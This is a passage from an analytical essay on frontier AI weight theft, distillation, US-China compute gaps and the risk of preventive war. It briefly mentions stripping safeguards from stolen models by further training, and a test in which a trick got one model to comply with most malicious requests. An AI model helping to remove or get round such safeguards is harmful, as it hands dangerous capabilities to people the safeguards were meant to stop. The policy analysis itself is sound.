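The people who decide how fast to build may lose little from theft, however. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia would struggle to make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Theft by a foreign government would therefore take few customers from the company that trained the model, and companies build models largely for their customers. A government seeking military superiority would care more about a rival having a copy, but for now companies set most of the pace.

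Even people who would like everyone to have the technology may keep racing. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that the most advanced AI should be available to everyone, openly and cheaply, and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control it. In the same post, quoted at length in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he said he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because other companies' models would improve even if he slowed down. One engineer's blog post isn't Chinese policy, and it is better evidence that laggards fear a monopoly than that sharing would stop the race.

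Copying can also make the leader angry. In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model, Lawfare reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios had accused the company of covert, large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List restrictions, which limit what American firms may sell to a company, "will be on the table". Distillation takes much less from the leader than weight theft would, so stolen weights would presumably provoke a stronger reaction. Still, these threats were economic, and sanctions are a much milder response than preventive war.

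### The dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman use theft as an argument against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They grant its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Rivals may keep pace if their spying works, so the project gives the US no lasting lead. If spying fails, they face domination and may attack. Either way, the project doesn't provide the security it was meant to provide.

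*The Manhattan Trap* considers three ways in which a US project to build superintelligence might avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not have realised what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States wouldn't need to race them. The United States might hide its progress, but so large a project would be very hard to hide. Or a rival might think its chance of winning was good enough that it didn't need to attack, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. A laggard that expects its spies to steal the leader's technology is in roughly this third position, and the same objection applies. Expected theft could therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk that somebody loses control of the technology.

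The prediction that rivals will attack if spying fails is open to more doubt. Wildeford and Delaney's point that a state may not dare to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival applies here too. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think a government might do so if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very fast. Katzke and Futerman answer that a government might be tempted to attack with only cyber or conventional weapons, because a nuclear reply would seem unlikely.

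The prospect of stealing a leader's AI makes war less likely only if the lagging state takes superintelligence seriously enough that it would otherwise risk a war over it, and trusts its spies enough to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman would rather both sides agreed not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other also shows restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above eight ninths, so it doesn't need to be nearly certain of its rival's restraint. This depends on mutual restraint being worth more than winning. For the supporters of racing in the table above, winning alone is worth 4 and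 mutual restraint only 3, so even conclusive evidence of a rival's restraint would not persuade them to hold back. Expected theft might help the two sides reach an agreement, since it lowers the value of winning alone.

### What happens when security improves

Spying that works now may stop working later, because a leader with poor security can improve it, and its rival can foresee this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels. At the top level, a developer can withstand a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. In 2025 they reported that most observers put the AI companies at level 2 or 3, and they thought it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could raise a company to level 4 or 5. A slower upgrade gives the rival more warning.

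A laggard that had been relying on theft would then face a deadline. Its access to the leader's network would be an expiring tool of the kind Axelrod and Iliev described, so it would have reason to use that access sooner and more boldly. It would also have a preventive motive, because it would expect to fall behind after the deadline, with no way to catch up and a poorer view of what the leader was doing. In the worked example, an upgrade that cut the chance of theft from 50% to zero would give the laggard a reason to fight that it did not have before.

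The easiest response would be to steal the best model available before the deadline. That might calm the laggard for a while, but the copy would become outdated. Banerjee argues that a thief learns little about how to do AI research from the weights alone, so the laggard would have to improve the copy with its own methods while the leader trained better models. The laggard could also try sabotage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there have been rather few cyberattacks with a great effect, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers.

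If the new security stopped sabotage as well as theft, a laggard that wanted to halt the project would have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this situation "dangerously unstable". In their example, a state starts to hide its work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet and fires on it. The commenter who defended MAIM also said that several changes could upset mutual vulnerability, including projects becoming harder to spy on or steal from.

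This is a serious argument about when to introduce security, but a weaker one against having it. A deadline frightens the laggard only if it expects something decisive to happen afterwards. As with burying data centres, the answer is to finish the security work early, before the leader's models could threaten a rival's survival. States also routinely keep weapons research secret, and their rivals rarely treat the secrecy itself as a reason to attack.

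### After the first theft

A successful theft could lead to better security. Suppose an American company with poor security trains a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it at once. The American government then locks the company down. Later American models are safe from theft, but Chinese research has sped up too, so the United States has to hurry to stay ahead. The theft has shortened the American lead, and the lockdown has ended the expectation of further theft that was supposed to calm both sides. Had the company been secure from the start, the United States would have had more months to spend on safety work or negotiation.

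People who think expected theft makes war less likely can reply that the lockdown would probably fail. Thousands of employees need to use a company's models on networks connected to the internet, and keeping a determined state out of such a system would be unprecedented. If theft continued after the lockdown, sprinting would not give the leader a secure lead. So part of the disagreement is about whether anyone can build security that keeps out a state, and how soon. If such security is possible, a leader is better off having it before its models become dangerous. Otherwise, both sides will keep expecting theft whatever the leader does, and the main danger is that a government wrongly believes it has kept the spies out.

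If a leader's main rival can steal its model, other thieves probably can too. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, worried most that somebody would use a stolen model to do something terrible. The model would serve that purpose even if the developer had a better one a few months later. A small group would struggle to buy enough chips unnoticed to run a large model for long and complicated work, but it would need very few to ask the model how to make a weapon.

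Theft by a third party does nothing to reassure the laggard, and it could worsen a crisis between the two main rivals. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods of operation, making it hard for a victim to identify its attacker. A third state with a copy of the leader's model might attack the leader and make it look like the laggard's work. The leader would be more likely to believe this if it already suspected the laggard of stealing the model. The same thief could also attack the laggard, so both rivals would have at least one shared reason to want the weights well guarded.

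## What a thief gains and what the leader keeps

Whether a stolen model would bring the laggard roughly level with the leader depends on what the laggard can do with the weights and on what the leader has besides the weights. Some writers expect theft to provoke an attack and others expect it to prevent one, but both tend to assume that the laggard would roughly catch up.

### What comes with the file

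A thief with enough chips can run the stolen model privately, so the leader can't monitor its use or cut off access. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further until it stops refusing requests such as help with making a weapon. A government that is behind in AI may not gain much from this, because it already has models that comply with such requests. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The government would gain a more capable model from the theft, whereas a terrorist group might care a good deal about removing the safeguards.

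The most valuable thing a thief gains is probably help with AI research. If a company has an unreleased model that makes its researchers five times as productive, a thief could use the same model for its own research. But testing the model's ideas still takes chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a laboratory with less compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. It can partly make up for this by using its compute more efficiently, as DeepSeek did.

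The file doesn't include the training data, the staff or the chips, and, as noted earlier, it reveals little about how to do AI research. (An exception would be a model trained on the company's internal documents, since the thief could simply ask it about them.)

The copy also goes out of date. If a laggard is seven months behind and doesn't use the copy to speed up its own research, the theft gives it a better model than it could build itself for only seven months.

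### How far behind the laggard is now

Researchers usually measure the gap in months by finding when the leading country's models first reached the laggard's current test scores. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by about four months.

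In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests in five fields, including cyber operations and mathematics. Developers could not have seen the questions on two of the tests. This may explain why CAISI's estimate is longer than four months, since a model can do well on a public test if its training data included the questions.

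Press reports of a narrowing gap mostly use percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which the gap averaged 10% to 15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Seven weeks later, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

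These reports may not contradict each other, because the score gap between two models shrinks as both approach a test's ceiling. On the scale CAISI uses, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks in a hard test, the stronger one solves about 91%, a gap of 41 percentage points. If the weaker model solves 95% of an easier test, the stronger one solves 99.5%, a gap of less than five. The lead in months is a better measure of what a thief would gain, and most recent estimates put it at four to nine.

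The gap in compute is much wider but harder to estimate. Anthropic reports an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans, which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would widen the gap.

But these figures cover what each company makes, and Chinese developers also use American chips, which Anthropic says they get in several ways. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law restricted the sale of such chips but not remote access to them. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that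 the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls, so today's ratio is presumably lower. Anthropic is an interested party, but its claim that chips are the main constraint also rests on statements by Chinese executives.

### Thefts so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading company's most advanced weights. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a spy agency would run a stolen model in secret. A company can train a model to react to a secret phrase and use that reaction to identify copies put online, but this won't detect a copy that stays inside a ministry.

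The best-known leak of model weights was in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted the files online. LLaMA was not the most capable model of its day, and the leak did not require breaking into Meta.

Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 exposed a frontier developer's code and one of its models, but not the weights. In March the company accidentally published around 500,000 lines of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak did not expose the weights, and Anthropic blamed human error in packaging a release. In April, Fortune covered a report that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, since its release, apparently by getting in through an outside vendor. David Lindner, a security specialist, thought a leak almost inevitable once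 thousands of people at some 40 companies had access. The April incident shows how quickly the wrong people can gain access to a restricted model, but Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it could not do to someone with a copy of the weights.

Distillation, by contrast, has happened on a very large scale, according to American companies and the US government. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Kratsios says in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

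The NSA, CISA and FBI make the most specific claims in their September advisory. They say that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the data it took from American models. They also say that distillation has made Chinese development significantly faster and is the core of these companies' strategy. Others in the industry reject the charge against Moonshot.

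If the agencies are right, distillation has already helped narrow the gap to its present four to nine months, and a crackdown on distillation could widen it. A wider gap would make weight theft more valuable to the lagging side, since a thief gains more when it starts further behind.

Distillation seems to copy some skills better than others. When the American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, it was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American institute, cautions that its overall cyber estimate rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. One possible reason for the gap is that American companies can refuse such requests, and an imitator can't learn from answers it never receives. If so, stolen weights would be worth much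 more than distillation for cyber tasks, because the thief would get the skill itself.

### What the leader's compute is worth after a theft

Suppose a leader has a model that can do 90% of the work of AI research. With its compute, the leader needs about 4 months to train a much better model and another 4 months to train a superintelligence. A rival steals the original model as soon as it is ready. The rival has a fifth of the leader's compute, and training time is inversely proportional to compute, so each step takes the rival 20 months.

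The leader finishes in 8 months and the thief in 40, so the leader is still 32 months ahead. Without the theft, the rival would have needed another 18 months to build the first model itself, and the leader would have finished 50 months ahead. The theft eliminates the leader's 18-month head start on the first model, but the leader keeps the 32 months that come from having more chips.

Both governments in this example could be badly frightened despite these comfortable-looking numbers, because neither is sure of them. The leader thinks there is an 80% chance that each of its own steps will take between 2 and 8 months. It knows less about the thief, so its range for each of the thief's steps is wider, from 5 to 80 months. The thief expects each of its own steps to take 10 to 40 months and each of the leader's to take 1 to 16. A leader that compares the low end of its range for the thief, 5 months,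 with the high end of its range for itself, 8 months, may conclude that it could easily lose.

That comparison is misleading because 5 months is the fast end of the range for one step, and the thief needs two. Even if each step took only 5 months, the thief would need 10, which is longer than the leader's central estimate of 8. The leader would lose only if it took more than 10 months and both of the thief's steps went quickly.

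The chance that the thief finishes first depends on how the errors in the estimates are related. Suppose each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, with the errors following a bell curve on a log scale, and a side that is slow at the first step is equally slow at the second. If the two sides' errors are independent, the leader should put the chance at about 9%, compared with well under 1% without the theft. But some of the leader's uncertainty is about how hard the steps are, and a step that proves hard for one side will probably be hard for the other. Allowing for that reduces the 9% to about 4%.

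So almost all the danger to the leader in this example comes from the width of the ranges. If the leader could estimate the thief's speed as precisely as its own, the 9% would fall to about 2%. But a government that believes the loser will be conquered might find even 2% alarming, and the risk would be real.

The leader's position also depends heavily on the compute ratio. The last column uses the same wide ranges, with independent errors.

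| Leader's compute as a multiple of the thief's | Thief's time to superintelligence, in months | Leader's margin after theft, in months | Leader's margin without theft, in months | Chance that the thief finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 26 | 28% |
| 3 | 24 | 16 | 34 | 18% |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 50 | 9% |
| 11 | 88 | 80 | 98 | 2% |

In this model, a single theft closes the gap completely only if the two sides have equal compute. The modeled theft also removes 18 months of the leader's advantage, whereas a theft today would remove only the present gap of four to nine months.

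The published figures compare countries, but the margin after a theft depends on the ratio of compute between two projects. If the United States had 11 times as much compute as China, but five American companies divided it equally while China put all of its compute into one project, each American company would have 2.2 times as much as the Chinese project. The American company's margin after a theft would be about 10 months instead of 80.

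A leader may also want to use some of its advantage for safety. If it gives half its compute to safety research, its two steps take 16 months instead of 8. It would still finish 24 months ahead if it had five times the thief's compute, but with only twice the thief's compute it would lose its whole lead, which would have been 18 months without the theft. Theft therefore does the most damage to a leader that has only a modest advantage in chips and wants to be careful.

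Extra chips may also help less than the model assumes. Some of the work in each step may take the same time however many chips a developer has, for example because one experiment has to finish before the next can begin. If such work took up half of the leader's 4 months, the thief would need 12 months for each step instead of 20, and the margin would fall from 32 months to 16.

The thief might also steal again, and the leader's compute protects it far less well against repeated thefts than against one. If the thief copied the second model when the leader finished it, at month 4, it would have one step left and would finish at month 24, only 16 months behind. If it stole the superintelligence, it would catch up as soon as it could run the copy, whatever the compute ratio had been. A follower that can copy each new model also avoids the cost of developing all the earlier ones.

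### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, contains the best-known story of weight theft. In its mid-2026, an invented Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind an invented American one, OpenBrain. China's leaders think their spies can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance.

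AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the American company OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main data centres off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By the autumn DeepCent is about two months behind OpenBrain.

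In the worked example, the thief falls steadily further behind after the theft because it is slower at every step, but in *AI 2027* the thief stays close. One reason may be that the Chinese government in the story pools much of the country's compute in a single project, while OpenBrain has only part of America's. In the example, a leader with twice the thief's compute is only 8 months ahead. The two-month lead in the story is also larger than it sounds, because AI is doing most of the research by then.

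*AI 2027* is useful for seeing what a theft might lead to, but it isn't evidence of how fast a thief could progress, because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the two-month gap. Their guess that Chinese companies would be about six months behind in mid-2026 was close to Epoch AI's average. The date of their imagined theft is still two months away.

### Which of these figures matter for which pressure

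The preventive motive depends largely on the compute ratio and on how well each side knows it. A leader with five times the thief's compute stays far ahead after one theft, so in Fearon's terms its chance of winning a later war falls much less than if theft made the two sides equal. This weakens both the case for attacking a laggard that is about to steal a model and the case that expected theft calms the laggard. A Chinese government that stole the first model in the example would still expect the United States to reach superintelligence 32 months before China. If it feared American domination before the theft, it would have nearly as much reason to fear it afterwards. Theft is most likely to reassure both sides if it leaves them close together and both can see that.

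Preemptive pressure depends on what each side's models could do to the other's forces during a crisis, and so on how many copies each side can run. Whether the laggard is four months behind or nine matters very little, because a crisis lasts hours or days. A thief with few chips might steal a model that is excellent at finding weaknesses in military networks but still be unable to search as many networks at once as the leader. The leader's extra chips would help only if they survived an attack, so the data centres that hold them become more tempting targets.

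For an exploitation window, the gap in one skill matters more than the average gap. If Kimi K3's weakness in offensive cyber tasks is typical, the American lead in those tasks has survived distillation better than the lead in general ability. Stolen weights could end the cyber lead in a day. Compute would protect the leader less here than in a race to superintelligence, because finding a flaw in one important program takes far fewer chips than training a new model, and a thief may need only one flaw.

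## Whether a short lead can become a lasting one

A leader that could make its lead permanent has far more to lose from theft, and more reason to take risks before it happens. The lead could become permanent economically, if the leader's economy grew so fast that nobody could catch up, or militarily, if even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist.

### When an economic lead grows

Technological leads have usually faded. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, examines the conditions under which a lead in AGI would grow instead. It models competition between a leading bloc and a following bloc. The leader can be ahead in AI quality, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in chips and data centres. In the model, AI can do any job a person can, so the bloc with more and better AI earns more and can spend some of the extra income on chips.

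When chips are plentiful, the fate of the lead depends on four yearly rates. (Sytsma uses Greek letters and reverses some of the signs.)

- k is the rate at which the quality gap closes through imitation and the spread of knowledge. If better AI speeds up AI research by enough to outweigh imitation, k is negative.
- f is the rate at which the gap in use closes.
- b measures how much wider use improves quality, for example by producing data to learn from.
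- e measures how much better quality widens use.

If x is the quality gap and z the gap in use, they change each year by:

change in x = b·z − k·x

change in z = e·x − f·z

The lead fades only if k × f is greater than b × e, meaning that imitation works faster than the loop in which better AI is used more and improves with use. If k is negative, this can never happen and the lead grows.

Scarce chips slow this loop but can start another, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips, uses more AI, improves it and earns more. If the chip gap closes at rate h and extra income turns into extra chips at rate m, the lead fades only if k × (h − m) is greater than b × m. If k and h are both 0.2, m is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, so the lead grows even though AI isn't improving itself and knowledge spreads fairly quickly.

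Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with rates drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. The table shows the results after 20 years for the case where investment responds quickly to new opportunities.

| Length of the head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but the income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
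| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but had almost no effect on whether the lead faded. With slower investment, the share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap fell to between 39% and 58%. In runs where the lead grew but didn't reach 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

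These percentages are shares of runs, and they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew k evenly from between −0.5 and 0.3, so about five runs in eight began with AI improving itself faster than rivals could imitate it, which guarantees a growing lead. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% began this way. Someone who thinks self-improvement on that scale is unlikely would expect far fewer runaway leads. Sytsma acknowledges this uncertainty and describes the results as patterns in the model rather than forecasts.

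The model's rates also stay constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would settle at some very large size instead of growing forever. The model leaves out alliances, wars and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI.

Even a runaway lead takes a long time to become overwhelming. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years when AI improves itself and about 14.5 years when the lead grows through investment and use alone. Some of the self-improvement runs took only three years. A leader that expects its weights to be stolen in six months can't build such a gap before the theft, so its lead would have to keep growing afterwards to become overwhelming.

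### What theft would do to a growing lead

Sytsma doesn't model theft, but there are two natural ways to add it. A single theft closes the quality gap once and leaves the rates unchanged. Repeated theft is a very fast form of imitation, so it raises k.

In Sytsma's illustrative case of self-improving AI, k is −0.1 and f, b and e are all 0.1. If chips are plentiful and the leader starts about 65% ahead in both quality and use, the income gap reaches 100-fold after about 12 years without theft. If a theft at the start wipes out the quality gap, the income gap still reaches 100-fold, after about 21 years, because the leader's wider use of AI rebuilds its lead in quality. With k at −0.5, the most extreme value in Sytsma's range, reaching 100-fold takes about four years without the theft and seven and a half with it. In both cases, one theft delays the leader by several years but doesn't change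 who wins.

Repeated theft can keep a short lead from becoming a lasting one. In the first case, the lead would fade if the thief halved the quality gap more often than about every three and a half years. In the extreme case, the thief would have to halve it more often than about every 14 months. A spy service that could copy each new model soon after its completion would easily do either, as long as its country could put the models to use.

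A thief that halved the gap every year would raise k by about 0.7, much more than the policies Sytsma tested. In one set of runs, the follower waited until the leader was five times richer and then tried to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of chips. The strongest version of this policy raised k by just 0.06. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of the cases with it.

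The months before a theft are therefore worth most to a leader that expects only one theft and whose AI is already speeding up its research. Even then, the gain from each extra month seems modest. In Sytsma's figures, doubling the head start from three months to six raised the share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap by six or seven percentage points. If the rival keeps stealing, a few more months don't make the lead last.

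### Why a rich country still can't invade a nuclear one

Income is also a poor measure of what one country can force another to do. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Such a country would once have been helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it very dangerous to invade, even for a rich country.

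Fearon compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. A serious confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. A lead in AI would remove that possibility only if it gave its owner either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against the ones that survived.

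Nuclear submarines are probably the hardest target. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained why in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

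An attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. Suppose an enemy has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. At 99% each, the chance is only 90%, and a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI seems more likely to help against missile launchers that move by road. Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe the search for them as a classic problem of recognising patterns in large amounts of data, and the United States probably already collects that data faster than its analysts can study it. But the launchers' owner can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the launchers faster, and none of these measures needs AI as good as the attacker's.

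The attacker could also try to stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack on command networks the most plausible way to do this, because a deep bunker protects the commanders but not the digital links to their forces. Fearon replies that states already keep nuclear systems largely separate from other networks and could separate them more strictly. The links would also be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

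Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and no amount of intelligence can predict a truly random choice without information about how it was made. A state that feared missile defences could also smuggle small bombs into a rival's cities or hide them near that rival's ports. These responses might preserve deterrence while creating frightening risks, as Fearon partly acknowledges when he warns that the race to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign port, for example, would be hard to guard and easy to misunderstand if found.

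No government could test a disarming strike against the real target. It would have to trust an AI system's estimate that thousands of steps would all work the first time, and Fearon doubts that anyone could make such an estimate reliably. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it and then risk the country on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for a few years after 1945 and didn't use it to attack the Soviet Union.

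These are strong reasons to doubt that a state could gain a lasting military advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power, but they are weaker for smaller gains. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help the state that gets it first seize territory its rival cares less about, and might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Gaining or losing a short lead might matter in such cases.

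### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because of its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for a tenth of what the defender must spend to stop them. But designing, testing and certifying military hardware is mostly desk work. Pimpale thinks that if AI did that work, the leader's costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s while its rival's stayed the same. The leader could then afford satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

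Pimpale's own numbers make this look harder. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, only matching the missile's. The $100,000 interceptor in the article's example would require a hundredfold saving. At the two rocket companies the article examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up between about half and two thirds of spending. These are the parts AI could most easily take over, and removing them entirely would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings because component prices also include a lot of research and testing. That is plausible, but getting from a threefold to a tenfold saving depends on it.

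The plan would also take years, during which theft could undo the advantage. If the rival stole the models that made the leader's interceptors cheap, it could use them to make its own missiles cheap. A tenfold saving on both sides would restore the original ten-to-one cost ratio in the missile's favour. The rival would still need factories and enough chips, but it would have to build far less than the leader.

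The better reason to doubt Fearon is that AI may advance too quickly for states to respond. He expects states to answer each new threat to their deterrent, but that takes time. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a leader might find new ways to locate submarines before its rival had built any decoys. Winter-Levy accepts that such windows of vulnerability could open whenever AI progress outruns a state's ability to adapt. The rival could at least see new satellites and interceptors, but it might not notice software that better analyzed data the leader already collected, so it could be exposed without knowing it.

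But the leader would have to adapt too. Winter-Levy points out that a strike with no room for error would need a great deal of rehearsal. A government's laboratory might have the means to win a nuclear war months before its forces could use them. If the laggard stole the software during those months, it could use the copy to find out which of its own submarines were exposed.

Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, looks at the same period from the rival's side. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of building hotlines, shared ideas and military contacts, but AI could change the balance in weeks or months. Brundage warns that a state that believed another was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, although the motive would be preventive.

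Theft would reduce this danger. Brundage expects weak security to keep other states close behind the United States. A rival would have more reason to worry if the new threat came from hardware, such as a fleet of underwater drones, because it couldn't copy hardware as quickly as software.

### Acting on a lead that only looks decisive

Even if Fearon is right about submarines, a war could still begin because someone thought he was wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Pimpale expects that if major powers come to believe AI may weaken their deterrents, they will build more weapons, allow themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching missiles as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. Those changes would make a false alarm more dangerous even if a disarming strike never became possible.

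Beliefs about permanence also change how harmful a theft seems. In the earlier example based on Fearon's bargaining model, preventing a theft was worth 1.8 years of the whole prize if the lead would otherwise last forever, and about 0.18 years if the laggard would catch up a year later anyway. A government that gave permanence only a 10% chance would value prevention at about 0.34 years, nearly twice the lower figure, and one that gave it a 50% chance would value prevention at about one year. Since nobody can yet measure that chance, two sensible advisers could reach very different conclusions about how much risk to take.

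The most direct evidence of how such beliefs affect decisions comes from RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team ran 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios in about a year. The two-hour sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players each. According to RAND, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers. Someone acting as the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present options, and the group recommends a response to the president.

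Predd and colleagues reported on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first of two turns, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for support. The players must judge whether either claim is credible and what being first would be worth.

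Their answer to that last question affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

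The exercises can't show that the belief caused the aggression. The organisers didn't assign beliefs at random, and a player who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend tough measures. The published summary doesn't report how many players took each view. As in any war game, the players risked nothing. Still, the players, who were policymakers, researchers and people from industry, disagreed about the value of being first even though they had received the same briefing. A real cabinet would probably disagree too, and the decision might depend more on who persuaded the president than on the size of the lead.

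Players also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. Sytsma's results suggest why this would be hard. A follower does best by acting while the gap is small, but a small gap that will grow can look much like one that will fade. Sytsma therefore warns that waiting for certainty may mean waiting too long. A government that acted on this warning might sabotage a rival whose lead would have faded anyway.

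Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House and RAND collection, see uncertainty as a reason for calm. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, and they think a state that did get ahead would be too unsure of its lead to attempt anything dramatic. Their argument is persuasive about the leader, which would be gambling on an advantage it couldn't measure. It is less reassuring about the laggard, which couldn't rule out that the leader was much further ahead than it appeared.

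Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks a long, murky approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and prefers quick progress that rivals can observe. But faster progress also leaves less time to repair a deterrent, and a company in a race has commercial reasons to hide what it is doing.

Some of the people best placed to describe AI also gain from making it sound decisive. Mueller observes that the American government has fairly little influence over expectations about AGI compared with companies and individuals seeking investment. A claim that the first company to reach AGI will have an unbeatable advantage may attract investors, but Chinese officials can also read it.

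## What states did when a military lead was about to end

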